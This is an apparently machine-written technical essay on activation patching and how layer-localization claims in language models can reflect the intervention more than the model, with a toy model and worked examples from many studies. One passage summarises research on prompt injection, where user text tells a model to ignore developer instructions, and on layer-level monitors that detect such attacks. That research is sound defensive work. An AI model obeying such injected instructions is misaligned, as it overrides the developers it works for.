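# When a Layer Localization Result Reflects the Intervention and Not the Model

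## What does it mean to say that a computation happens in a particular layer?

Layer localization tries to find which layer of a neural network performs a particular computation. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, usually several dozen, and researchers often report findings such as "the model recalls the fact at layer 12". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) counts localization among the basic goals of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. The evidence mostly comes from interventions, in which a researcher alters the model's internal state at one layer after another and notes where this changes the output most. The resulting layer number depends on both the model and how the researcher set up the intervention.

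Engineers want a layer number so that they know which layer's weights to edit to correct a stored fact, where to add a vector that steers the model's behaviour, and which layer a safety monitor should watch. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats locating the responsible parts as the step before steering or improving a model, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) combines localization and fact editing in one tool.

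### Transformers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token occupies a position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The layer state is the set of residual-stream vectors at all positions after a given layer.

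Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head takes information from the residual stream at some positions and adds it to the stream at another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position without access to any other. Anything that travels from one token to another therefore travels through attention. In symbols, with h(L, p) for the residual stream at position p after layer L:

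h(L, p) = h(L−1, p) + a(L, p) + m(L, p)

Here a(L, p) is what the attention block adds and m(L, p) is what the MLP adds. Both are component outputs, as is the contribution of a single head. The term a(L, p) can depend on the previous layer's vectors at many positions, while m(L, p) depends only on h(L−1, p) + a(L, p). (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block.) Applying it repeatedly, back to the embedding h(0, p), gives a plain sum:

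h(L, p) = h(0, p) + a(1, p) + m(1, p) + … + a(L, p) + m(L, p)

Elhage and colleagues note that information a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The vector after layer 20 therefore contains whatever layers 1 to 20 added and did not delete.

Several recent models keep a few parallel streams at each position instead of one, a design called hyper-connections, which *GHC* (2026) develops further. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that they do not carry over directly to these models.

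### Activation patching

Activation patching means running a model on one prompt while replacing chosen internal activations with those saved from a run on another. The two prompts must match except in the detail of interest, as in Zhang and Nanda's "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The run on the first prompt, which produces the answer "Paris", is called the clean run, and the run on the second is called the corrupted run because it does not produce that answer. Patching happens in a third run, which uses one of these prompts and activations saved from the run on the other.

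To measure the effect one needs a score. A common choice is the logit difference, where a logit is the raw number a model assigns to each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. For the example it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Recovery puts the patched run's score on a scale between the other two:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

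Suppose the clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run −4. If a patch into the corrupted run lifts the score to 2, recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, computes this ratio for every combination of layer and token position.

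That example used denoising, which patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the original ones. With noising, an ineffective patch leaves recovery at 1, and a damaging one lowers it. If noising the same place lowers the score from 4 to 3, recovery is (3 + 4) / 8 = 0.875, a loss of one eighth. The two results are consistent, even though denoising restores three quarters of the gap and noising removes only an eighth of it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things and are not symmetric.

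The researcher also has to choose whether to replace the residual stream at one position, the residual stream at every position of a layer at once (full-position patching), or only a component's output. Repeating the patch at each layer and plotting the effect gives a layer curve, and the layer with the largest effect is the peak layer. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda applies the "layer L" patch before layer L has added anything, whereas many others patch after it, so the same result can have layer numbers that differ by one.

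### Four readings of "it happens at layer L"

The sentence can mean at least four things:

1. The information is present in the layer state after L.
2. Later layers use it from there.
3. Layer L wrote it, that is, worked it out and added it to the residual stream.
4. Layer L moved it from one position to another.

In real models, the first layer where information can be decoded is sometimes much earlier than the first layer where a given intervention changes the behaviour. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied prompt injection, in which a user's text tells a model to ignore its developer's instructions. Their main test model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell attacks from harmless questions, and it reached at least 80% accuracy at every layer. They then took runs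 in which the model had obeyed the attack and replaced the residual stream at the last prompt token with its average over runs in which the model had resisted. This had little effect through layer 18, but at layer 24 it turned obedience into refusal in 90.5% of cases.

A residual-stream patch can therefore show that information is present, but not that it is absent. If the pasted vector changes the answer in the expected way and a control vector of similar size does not, the pasted vector held the relevant difference. If the answer does not change, the information may still be there but have no effect from that position.

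Such a patch most directly tests whether later layers use the information. When Wen and colleagues overwrite the last token's state after layer 24 and the model refuses, the remaining twelve layers must have turned that change into a different answer. This result covers only one position in one kind of run, and other positions, layers or components may hold the same usable information (redundancy). It also covers only the contrast between the two inputs. Patching between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum can reveal what depends on the landmark, but it will miss whatever leads the model to predict a place name, because that part is the same in both runs.

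Whether layer L *wrote* the information is another matter, and the sum above shows why. Let Δ stand for the clean value minus the corrupted value. At a single position,

Δh(L, p) = Δh(0, p) + Δa(1, p) + Δm(1, p) + … + Δa(L, p) + Δm(L, p)

A residual-stream patch at layer L replaces this entire sum, of which layer L contributes the last two terms. The outcome depends only on the total, so it would be the same if layer L had added nothing and all of the difference had come from layer 3.

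The natural remedy is to patch component outputs. When Wen and colleagues patched only the attention output or only the MLP output at layer 24, the flip rate fell from 90.5% to 21.4% in each case. They concluded that the signal mostly arrives from earlier layers, and they describe layer 24 as a point of leverage, not as the place where the model first computes its decision. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because they did not patch both outputs together. A flip is all-or-nothing for each prompt, so two partial pushes could together flip more prompts than the separate rates suggest.

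Heimersheim and Nanda point out another limitation of component patches: a component's clean output comes from a run in which all the earlier layers were also clean. If an MLP's clean output restores the answer, the MLP may have computed the answer or passed on what an earlier layer supplied. Motivated by this problem, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Weight Patching* which weights store an ability. They copied the weights of individual heads and neurons from a model fine-tuned to follow instructions into its untuned counterpart, keeping the input fixed. The candidate sources they found were in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal. Their measure was an internal direction that they associate with instruction following, so the result depends on how well that direction captures it. Still, the result separates producing a signal during a run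 from storing the ability in the weights, a distinction that the phrase "layer L wrote it" obscures.

A layer can also be where attention moves information from one token position to another, and patching the residual stream at single positions can narrow down which layers do this. Nanda's example is GPT-2 Small completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John". Patching has an effect at the second name in early layers, and the effect shifts to the last token around layers 7 and 8. Nanda cautions that the plot shows where information about the name goes, not what the model computes from it. The plot could look the same whether the model detects at the second name that "John" is repeated and moves that result to the last token, or moves only the name and makes the comparison there.

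A more direct way to test where information moves is to block the attention that would carry it. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model takes the option's score from a marker token placed before them. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model followed the name in 67% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16%, while accuracy with the names in their proper places stayed at 90%. Yet a probe could identify the name from the marker's vector at layer 0, the first layer. The marker token is the same for every option, so attention must already have brought some information about the name there. The behaviour did not need this early transfer. Before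 the experiment, the researchers had predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of the network.

Researchers can sometimes distinguish the readings within a single task. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Residual-stream patches showed that the answer was present at the last token from about layer 18, but not whether the model had computed it there or copied it from elsewhere. The researchers then used weekday questions, patching the last token's vector at layer 15 from one question, such as "two days after Monday", into another, such as "five days after Thursday". In 81% of such cases, the model combined the new number with the old day, which in this example gives Saturday. So the number had reached the last token before the day did, and the two had not yet been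 combined.

Feucht and colleagues then patched small subspaces of the residual stream (a handful of directions within the vector) just before and just after the MLP of layer 18. Before the MLP, they could swap the starting month, weekday or hour independently of the number, with 93 to 99% accuracy. After it, accuracy for months dropped by about 80 points, and they could now swap the answer itself. This is good evidence that the MLP of layer 18 does a large part of the addition, and it required interventions on the inputs, on the result and on either side of a single block. The onset at layer 18 in the original patching curve was equally consistent with copying.

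Which reading matters depends on the purpose. A monitor needs information that can still be detected when an attack is disguised. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a classifier on layer 1 caught 13.3% of attacks written with digits in place of letters, while classifiers on layers 24 and 36 caught all of them. Steering needs a layer where the information is present and later layers use it. Someone who wants to remove a capability from the weights needs to know where it is stored. A residual-stream patch provides evidence that later layers use the information at a given layer, and it is a mistake to report this as evidence that the layer computes it.

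### A toy model with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct layer in a real model in advance, so it helps to start with a toy model whose mechanism is fixed by hand. The toy has six layers and two positions, a source position and a final position. It resembles Laya, where markers pick up option names in the middle of the network, but it is much simpler because it has only one head, in one layer. In Laya, the largest effect of blocking a single layer was 41.2 points, in layer 16, and disabling any single head changed the rate at which the model followed the name by at most 8.8 points.

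The source token holds a fact, represented by a single number v. In the clean run v = 1, and in the corrupted run v = −1. The final position starts with 0, meaning that it holds nothing about the fact. Attention in layer 4 copies the number from the source position to the final position, and the source keeps its own copy. No other attention block and no MLP adds anything. After layer 6 the model reads its answer from the final position, and the number there is the score. Written out:

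h(L, source) = v for L = 0 to 6

h(L, final) = 0 for L = 0 to 3, and v for L = 4 to 6

score = h(6, final)

The clean score is therefore 1 and the corrupted score is −1, so the recovery formula simplifies to (patched score + 1) / 2. By construction, layer 4 moves the fact, and no layer computes anything new from it. A patch "at layer L" replaces vectors after layer L has finished, and layer 0 means the embeddings, before any layer has run.

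## Why does copying a layer's whole state succeed at every layer?

Suppose we run the toy model on the corrupted prompt and, after layer 2, replace the vectors at both positions with those from the clean run. The source position now holds 1 and the final position holds 0. Layer 4 copies the 1 to the final position, so the score is 1 and recovery is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If we replace them after layer 5, both positions receive a 1, and recovery is again 1. Recovery is 1 at all seven depths from 0 to 6, although only layer 4 does anything. Real models also show the same recovery at every depth, which is easy to mistake for a discovery about the model.

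### The identity

Write H(L) for the layer state after layer L. Each layer computes its output from the state it receives. With F_L for everything that layer L does,

H(L) = F_L(H(L−1))

Let N be the number of layers and R the step that turns the last state into the output. Then

output = R(F_N(… F_{L+1}(H(L)) …)) = G_L(H(L))

where G_L is shorthand for everything that happens after layer L. Full-position patching puts the clean state into the corrupted run and lets the same remaining layers process it:

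patched output = G_L(H_clean(L)) = clean output

Any score that depends only on the output then takes its clean value, so the numerator and denominator of the recovery formula are equal and recovery is 1. The only requirement is that the clean and corrupted scores differ, since otherwise the ratio is 0/0.

No step of this argument depends on the values of the weights, so a model with random weights also gives 1 at every layer. The residual stream doesn't have to preserve anything either. The result would be the same if every layer erased its input and wrote something new, as long as no information bypassed the layer state. Patching all the embeddings at layer 0 is the same as typing in the clean prompt, and patching after the last layer copies a finished result. At any layer in between, the clean run does the first part of the clean computation and the patched run does the rest.

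Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tried this on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M (30 layers) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (24 layers). They copied the state from a run on "What is the capital of Australia?" into a run on "What language is spoken in France?" The patched model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. They also compared its next-token probabilities with those of the ordinary Australia run, using the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 only when they are identical. It was exactly 0 at every layer of both models.

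Qasim and colleagues tested only one pair of questions, but more pairs would have added little because, as they note, the zero is exact: the same weights process the rest of the computation. The demonstration suits their aim, which was to save memory by showing that the residual stream contains everything the later layers need. It provides no information about where SmolLM2 recalls that Canberra is the capital.

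### Other patches that cannot fail

Like full-position patching, one intervention on the inner workings of attention has a result fixed in advance. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual-stream vector. It compares the query with the keys of the positions it can attend to, and the comparison determines how much of each position's value the head takes.

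*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In a typical prompt, "foo" follows each pleasant sentence and "bar" follows each complaint, and the model has to label a new sentence. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reverses the right answer. Gao and Gao kept the original prompt but replaced the keys and values at the label tokens, in every layer, with those from the swapped prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this lowered the log-probability of the original answer relative to the other label by 7.18 nats, reducing its odds by a factor of about 1,300. The drop was 5.55 nats in SmolLM3-3B and 4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. In all three models, the drop matched the effect of actually swapping the labels in the prompt.

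It would be tempting to conclude that the models store the mapping at the label tokens. But Gao and Gao prove that the match had to occur. Let prompts A and B have the same length and differ only at a set of positions S. Run the model on B, and in every layer replace the keys and values at S with those from the run on A. The proof goes by induction over layers:

1. Before the first layer, every position outside S has the same token in both prompts, and therefore the same vector as in the run on A.
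2. Suppose this is true of the vectors entering some layer. A position outside S then computes the same query as in the run on A. The keys and values it reads from outside S also agree, by assumption, and those it reads from S agree because of the patch. Attention therefore adds the same vector as in the run on A.
3. The MLP works on one position at a time, so it adds the same vector too, and the agreement carries over to the next layer.

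The position that gives the answer lies outside S, so the model produces the output of prompt A. This holds for any weights, and S need not be related to the task. Gao and Gao credit a reviewer with pointing this out and checking it on random transformers. They conclude that exact recovery is only a check that their code patches what it is supposed to patch.

In the same study, the researchers also replaced the keys and values at all positions of Qwen3-4B in only layers 21 to 29 of its 36, and the score fell by 7.15 nats. The original labels could still have reached the final position through earlier or later layers, but they made almost no difference. This is a finding about the model, unlike the nearly identical figure of 7.18. No theorem predicts this result or the one in SmolLM3, where patching only the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 gave 2.94 of the 5.55 nats.

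The guaranteed results occur because the patch intercepts every path from the tokens where the two prompts differ to the answer. Full-position patching intercepts these paths at one depth, and the patch by Gao and Gao intercepts them wherever they leave the label tokens. Replacing even a single vector can be enough. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patches Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information along the text in a running memory instead of using attention. Replacing the last block's output at the position that gives the answer yielded a recovery of 1.000 with no variation, because nothing after that block uses any other position. The study treats this as a check on the procedure and takes its evidence from the previous block, where recovery is nearly complete even though one more block still has to process the corrupted text at the other positions.

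### A flat curve read as a finding

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied full-position patching to an 18-layer version of TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that takes table rows with known labels plus a new row and predicts the missing label in one pass. In one of their tasks, each row has three random numbers a, b and c, and the label is a·b + c. They corrupted b, restored the full residual stream after one layer at a time, and found about 100% recovery at every layer. They describe this as "consistent with a highly distributed representation" in which enough information for the correct prediction survives throughout the network.

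The curve is equally consistent with the layers sharing the work and with one layer doing all of it. Suppose we change the toy model so that each of its six layers copies one sixth of the fact v to the final position. After layer 3, the clean state is 1 at the source and 0.5 at the final position. If we patch it in, layers 4 to 6 add the other half, and the score is 1. In the original toy, where layer 4 does all the copying, the clean state after layer 3 is 1 at the source and 0 at the final position, and the score is also 1. Recovery is 1 at every depth in both models.

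In terms of probability,

P(flat curve | distributed) = P(flat curve | localized) = 1

The likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing the curve should not change anyone's opinion. The remark about sufficient information is true of every model to which the identity applies. A question's embeddings also contain sufficient information for the model to work out the answer.

The same paper contains evidence of a change with depth. TabPFN groups the inputs into blocks, which here correspond to a, b, c and the label to be predicted. Gupta and colleagues patched the output of the attention between these blocks, one block at a time. In layers 0 to 4, patching the corrupted block b had the largest effect, with recovery above 100%, while patching the label block had almost none. By layer 13 the label block had the largest effect, and at layer 17 patching it alone gave about 100% recovery. These patches replace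 a component's output, not the residual stream, so the results are not directly comparable with the whole-state curve. Still, the information about b apparently moves to the label block in the middle of the network, and the whole-state curve stays flat across those layers. The paper's main conclusions rest on interventions on single attention heads, so they still hold without the argument from the whole-state curve.

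A patch that covers most of the relevant positions can produce nearly the same flat line. When Khan and colleagues restored the markers, option names and descriptions in Laya together, recovery was at least 0.86 at every layer. When they restored only the names, recovery fell from 0.90 after layer 15 to 0.17 after layer 20. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids patching the residual stream at all positions, which it calls uninformative, and patches only the last token before the model's choice.

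### When recovery is not 1

The derivation assumes that the later layers' only input is the patched state, that they process it with the same weights and token positions as in the clean run, and that the whole state is copied to the right place. If full-position patching gives a recovery other than 1, at least one of these assumptions is false because of the model's architecture or the experiment. The result doesn't show where the model computes its answer.

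In some architectures, information can reach later layers without passing through the layer state. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used patching to study when models consult an expert. One of the models was Gemma-4-E4B, in which the last 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers instead of computing their own. If someone patches all positions of this model after layer 30, the final position receives its clean vector, but the remaining layers still attend to keys and values from the corrupted run, so recovery can fall below 1.

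Patching single positions in this model can also mislead. You and colleagues note that later layers do not read the states of non-final positions from layer 23 onward. Patching those states therefore has no effect on the next token, whatever the weights. A researcher who saw the effect vanish at layer 23 might report that the model had finished gathering information by then, even though the designers had fixed the cut-off. The identity holds only if the state includes the shared keys and values and, in models with hyper-connections, all the parallel streams.

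Information can also enter after the patch. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 70.3% of questions correctly with the frames in order and 56.8% with them shuffled. Rahman then ran the models on the shuffled video but replaced the vectors of all video tokens at the first layer's input with those from the ordered run. The text tokens start out the same in both runs, so this patch restored the whole state. Accuracy returned exactly to its in-order value in all three Molmo2 models and both PerceptionLM models. Qwen3-VL-4B reached only 68.7%, recovering 0.88 of the accuracy lost to shuffling, and the 8B version recovered 0.91.

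The difference comes from Qwen3-VL's DeepStack feature, which adds more visual information inside the first three layers. In the patched run, this information still came from the shuffled video. When Rahman patched the inputs to all three layers, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point. A reader who didn't know about DeepStack could easily take the rise from 0.88 to about 1 as evidence that the model computes the order of the frames in its first three layers.

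A layer's state also may not contain the token positions. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in each attention block by an angle that depends on the token's position number, so the output depends on both the state and the position numbers. Rahman gave Qwen3-VL-4B an intact video but reversed the position numbers, and accuracy fell from 70.3% to 65.5%. Accuracy stayed at 65.5% when Rahman inserted the exact normal state at the video tokens before layer 3 but kept the numbers reversed in the later layers. This was not quite a whole-state patch, because the text tokens kept their vectors from the reversed run, but that alone probably doesn't explain why accuracy didn't recover at all. Qasim and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to rebuild keys and values from the residual stream in Gemma 3-4B. In 29 of its 34 layers, they recovered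 the values exactly but not the keys, because the keys also depended on a token's place within a sliding window.

Position numbers matter in practice because researchers often batch prompts and pad the shorter ones with filler tokens. Shifting every token equally is harmless under ordinary rotary encoding, because the comparison between a query and a key is affected by position only through the distance between them, but an uneven shift changes some of those distances. An attention mask made for the corrupted prompt can also make the model ignore real tokens in the clean prompt or attend to its filler.

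When prompts differ in length, "the same state at every position" has no clear meaning. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses prompts in which different sums of money and time spans take up different numbers of tokens, and matches positions by lining up section markers such as "TASK" and "ACTION" and interpolating between them. This is a sensible way to compare similar parts of two prompts, but fitting four clean positions into three loses at least one vector. The model then receives a state that neither prompt produced, and any recovery below 1 may come from the matching.

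When an answer has several tokens, the identity covers only the first. Suppose a researcher patches all positions after layer 20 and then lets the model generate the answer. In layers 1 to 20, each new token still attends to keys and values from the corrupted prompt. The second token of the answer can therefore differ from that of the clean run unless the researcher also patches the new positions.

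Researchers sometimes drop one of the assumptions on purpose. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes exchanging states between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. The layers after the patch then have different weights from those in the run that supplied the state, so the outcome isn't guaranteed, even when the exchange covers all positions. Differences between layers can therefore be informative. In this case, exchanging all positions had the clearest effect below layer 12. But the differences can also result from mixing the two models. In one comparison, inserting the fine-tuned model's states at layer 12, at the positions after a text, brought the base model's score to −0.48, while the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04.

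### An unexplained result in StableLM-2

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), Marín ran models on questions followed by either a correct or an incorrect answer. Marín replaced the input to one layer of the incorrect run with the state from the correct run, and measured recovery of the correct token's logit. Recovery averaged about 0 at all depths in LLaMA-2 13B. In Mistral 7B, it averaged 0.21 in the middle layers and 0.16 in the late ones, with a standard deviation near 1. StableLM-2 1.6B recovered fully at every layer, averaging 1.13 in the middle layers, 1.01 in the late ones and 1.38 on one group of questions.

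Marín rejected the StableLM-2 result because a patch at the input to the first layer cannot supply an answer the model has yet to compute, and because recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1. He traced the problem to the code. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name from the other two models, and the code put saved states into the wrong layers, so every depth received a nearly finished state. He has corrected the code but has not yet rerun the model.

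The diagnosis may well be right, but the first reason for it is wrong. The paper's methods section describes single-token answers, which would mean the two runs differ only at the last position. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so all earlier vectors are the same in both runs. Copying the last vector then restores the whole clean state, and recovery must be exactly 1 for every question at every layer, including the first, where the patch swaps the wrong token for the right one. The second reason is too broad, since partial patches can overshoot, as block b did in TabPFN. It does apply here, because a correct whole-state patch cannot produce an average recovery of 1.38 with a standard deviation of 0.74.

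By the same argument, the results near 0 in LLaMA-2 and Mistral are also wrong, though Marín accepts them as valid. They may be near 0 because the answers were longer than one token. The paper's examples are full sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." With answers like these, the runs would differ at several positions, and a patch at the last position would leave the others corrupted. But if the patch covered all positions of two equally long prompts, recovery would still have to be 1.

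Marín cautiously reads the curves near 0 as consistent with a process spread over many layers. Gupta and colleagues interpreted a curve near 1 in much the same way. The value was inevitable in TabPFN, and nobody can interpret it in LLaMA-2 and Mistral until we know which positions the patch replaced.

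## How does the choice of token positions decide where the effect appears?

In the toy model, the fact starts at the source position, layer 4 copies it to the final position, and the model reads its answer there. If we patch only the source position after layer 2, replacing its vector in the corrupted run with the clean one, layer 4 copies the 1 and the score is 1. The same patch after layer 5 has no effect, because the final position already holds −1 and no remaining layer reads the source.

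Patching only the final position does the reverse. After layer 2, the clean and corrupted vectors there are both 0, so the patch changes nothing and layer 4 still brings in the −1. After layer 5 the clean vector is 1, and that becomes the score. Recovery at each depth is:

| Patched after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
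| Final only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who patched the source position might report that the model handles the fact in its early layers. One who patched the final position might report late layers, and one who patched both might report that the work is spread over the whole network. All three would be describing the same mechanism, but they would miss the handoff at layer 4, where attention moves the information from one token position to another. The handoff is visible in the table only as the point where the first row drops and the second rises.

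### The ends of the curves are known in advance

Suppose a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt differ in one token, which is not the last. Patching that token's vector before the first layer is equivalent to running the clean prompt, so recovery is 1. Patching the last token's vector there replaces it with an identical one, so recovery is 0. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last position's vector alone, so patching that vector gives a recovery of 1 and patching the differing token's vector gives 0.

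These four values are the same for any weights, so a source-token curve has to fall somewhere and a final-token curve has to rise somewhere. Source-token patches therefore tend to have larger effects at early layers, and final-token patches at late ones. The model's weights determine where the change happens and how abrupt it is.

To see what a drop means, compare patching the source after layer L−1 with patching it after layer L. The tokens before the source are the same in both prompts, and the source cannot read the tokens after it. Once it has its clean vector, it therefore develops exactly as in the clean run, and after layer L both patched runs have the same vector there. They can differ only at later positions, and only because layer L's attention read the clean source in one run and the corrupted source in the other. With r for recovery,

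r_source(L−1) − r_source(L) = effect of layer L reading the clean source instead of the corrupted one

The same comparison works at the final position, which no other position can read:

r_final(L) − r_final(L−1) = effect of layer L reading clean earlier positions instead of corrupted ones

The height of a curve is only a cumulative sum of these steps. The source curve ends at 0, so r_source(L) is the sum of all the drops after layer L. A recovery of 1 at layer 5 may therefore be entirely due to what layer 20 reads.

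Single-position curves can also distinguish two models that full-position patching could not. Consider a variant of the toy in which each of the six layers copies one sixth of the fact. If we patch the source after layer L, the final position already holds L sixths of the wrong number, and the remaining layers add their share of the right one. Recovery is 1 − L/6 for the source and L/6 for the final position, so the curves are ramps instead of steps.

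A ramp in real data is harder to interpret because researchers usually average over many prompts. The average would slope even if the handoff took place in a single layer on each prompt, as long as that layer varied between prompts. Each step also measures one layer's reading when the earlier layers have read one version of the prompt and the later layers read the other. It can therefore miss a layer whose work another layer repeats.

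### Handoffs in Llama and Qwen

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) comes close to running the toy experiment on a real model. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and solved about 99% of three-digit additions in the form "Calculate: 314+208 = ". Every sum was a single token. Yan took pairs of problems that the model got right and copied vectors from one into the other, either at the last token or at every token before it. A patch counted as successful only if the model then gave exactly the sum of the problem the vectors came from.

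| Patched after layer | Last token only | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.00 | about 0.99 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | about 0.00 |

The values at the two ends were guaranteed, but the switch between them could have been gradual. The strict criterion makes the sudden switch more convincing. If the switch had taken several layers, the last token would have held a mixture of two problems at some depth, and neither patch should have produced a correct sum there. Yan reports no depth at which both patches failed.

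Yan places the boundary at layer 16 in some passages and at layer 17 in others. The subtraction above shows that 17 is correct, since a last-token patch fails after layer 16 and works after layer 17. The attention ablations also support 17. Accuracy fell to about 0 when Yan switched off attention in layers 17 to 32, but stayed at 99.9% or more when the ablation began at layer 18.

Yan calls this depth the "result-writing boundary", but the patches don't establish that the result is written there. After layer 17, the last token's vector contains everything the model needs to give the sum. It could contain the sum itself or the two numbers, still to be added. The model could also have added the numbers earlier, at the equals sign, with layer 17 only copying the result. Separate curves for the numbers and the equals sign, which are grouped together under "other tokens", would help distinguish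 these possibilities.

Feucht and colleagues did patch tokens separately in the related Llama-3.1-8B, using 4,096 pairs of weekday questions. Replacing the vector at the starting day made the model count from the new day, but only until about layers 15 to 17. Their last-token patches, described earlier, carried over the number of days at layer 15 and the whole answer from about layer 18. The same short calculation therefore seems to happen around layer 15, before layer 17 or from layer 18, depending on which token is patched and what counts as success. Together, these results suggest that the starting day reaches the last token just before the answer appears there.

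The researchers infer that a head in layer 18 brings in the day. The curve is consistent with this, but a decline spread over a few layers could also mean that several layers read the day.

Replacing the whole vector at the last token did not cleanly swap the day at any layer, because the number always arrives there before the day, so replacing a vector that contains the day also replaces the number. The subspace patches described earlier showed that the day was there just before the MLP of layer 18. On its own, the whole-vector curve would have been misleading, since it might suggest that the day never reaches the last token.

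Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patched a single position in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each prompt asked for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and some prompts forbade the obvious word. In 250 prompts that forbade it, Rana replaced the vector at the position that produces the answer with the vector from the run without the prohibition. Rana then measured how much the probability of the forbidden word changed.

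Through layer 17, the average change was below 0.01. In the 125 prompts where the model had obeyed, it was no more than 0.07 at layer 25, then rose to 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In the 125 prompts where the model had disobeyed, the prohibition had, on average, made the forbidden word more likely, and the patch made it less likely, by up to 0.15 at layer 24.

Rana's introduction concludes that early layers have no effect, but the results section rightly adds that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions. A model that processed the instruction entirely in layers 0 to 10, at the instruction's own tokens, could show the same lack of effect in the early layers.

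The largest value, 0.38, is no more informative. It comes from the last layer, where the patched run must give the same probability as the prompt without the prohibition. It is therefore the average difference in probability between the two prompts, which one could measure from the model's outputs alone.

The rise between layers 25 and 27 is a real finding. Replacing the answer position's vector after layer 25 with one from a run without the prohibition barely weakened the model's suppression of the forbidden word. Layers 26 and 27 must therefore be able to take enough information from the earlier tokens to restore most of that suppression. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, perhaps because the other layers compensated.

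These prompts do not allow a source-token curve, because the version without the prohibition has no tokens that correspond to it. A researcher would need a second prohibition of the same length that names a different word, such as "London" instead of "Paris". Patching the forbidden word's token at the embeddings would then have the full effect, and the layer at which that effect faded would be the interesting result.

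### When a wider patch changes the conclusion

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* includes a classification task that shows a handoff in two stages. Qwen3-4B, with layers 0 to 35, had to say whether a goal was short-term or long-term. One prompt of a pair might mention cooking a warm dinner for the family and the other becoming a top chef in the city. All prompts had 34 tokens, so the researchers could patch the residual stream at each position and layer without any matching problem. Averaged over 160 pairs, the effects fell into three bands:

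| Tokens patched | Layers with an effect |
|---|---|
| The goal | 0–19 |
| The words "short-term or long-term" in the question | 12–26 |
| The last token | 20–35 |

Information about the goal plausibly moves first to the words of the question and then to the last token. Because the bands overlap, some of it may also go directly to the last token.

At the last token alone, the intervention had no detectable effect on the logit difference through layer 19, and recovery then rose to about 80% by layer 27. At the goal tokens, the researchers' map shows strong effects from layer 0, as expected, since the goal is the only thing that differs between the prompts. When they compare all their methods, they write that the signal is absent from the residual stream in roughly the first 15 layers, which is true at the last token but not at the goal tokens.

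The researchers also patched component outputs, first at the last token and then at all 34 positions of a layer at once. Unlike patching the residual stream at all positions, patching a component's output at all positions has no guaranteed result, because what earlier layers wrote stays corrupted. At the last token, the attention outputs in layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 had the largest effects. When they patched all positions, layer 18 joined the top four, although it had not stood out at any single token. The researchers suggest that it contributes at several tokens, each time too weakly to detect. Layer 18 lies where the goal and question bands overlap, so it may help move information between them, but the researchers did not test this.

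The change was larger for the MLPs. When only the last token was patched, the main contributions came from layers 27, 28 and 31. When all positions were patched, most of the main contributions came from layer 18 and layers 8 to 11. This indicates that much of the MLP computation happens in the middle of the network, at other tokens, although patching only the last token would have led to the conclusion that it happens late.

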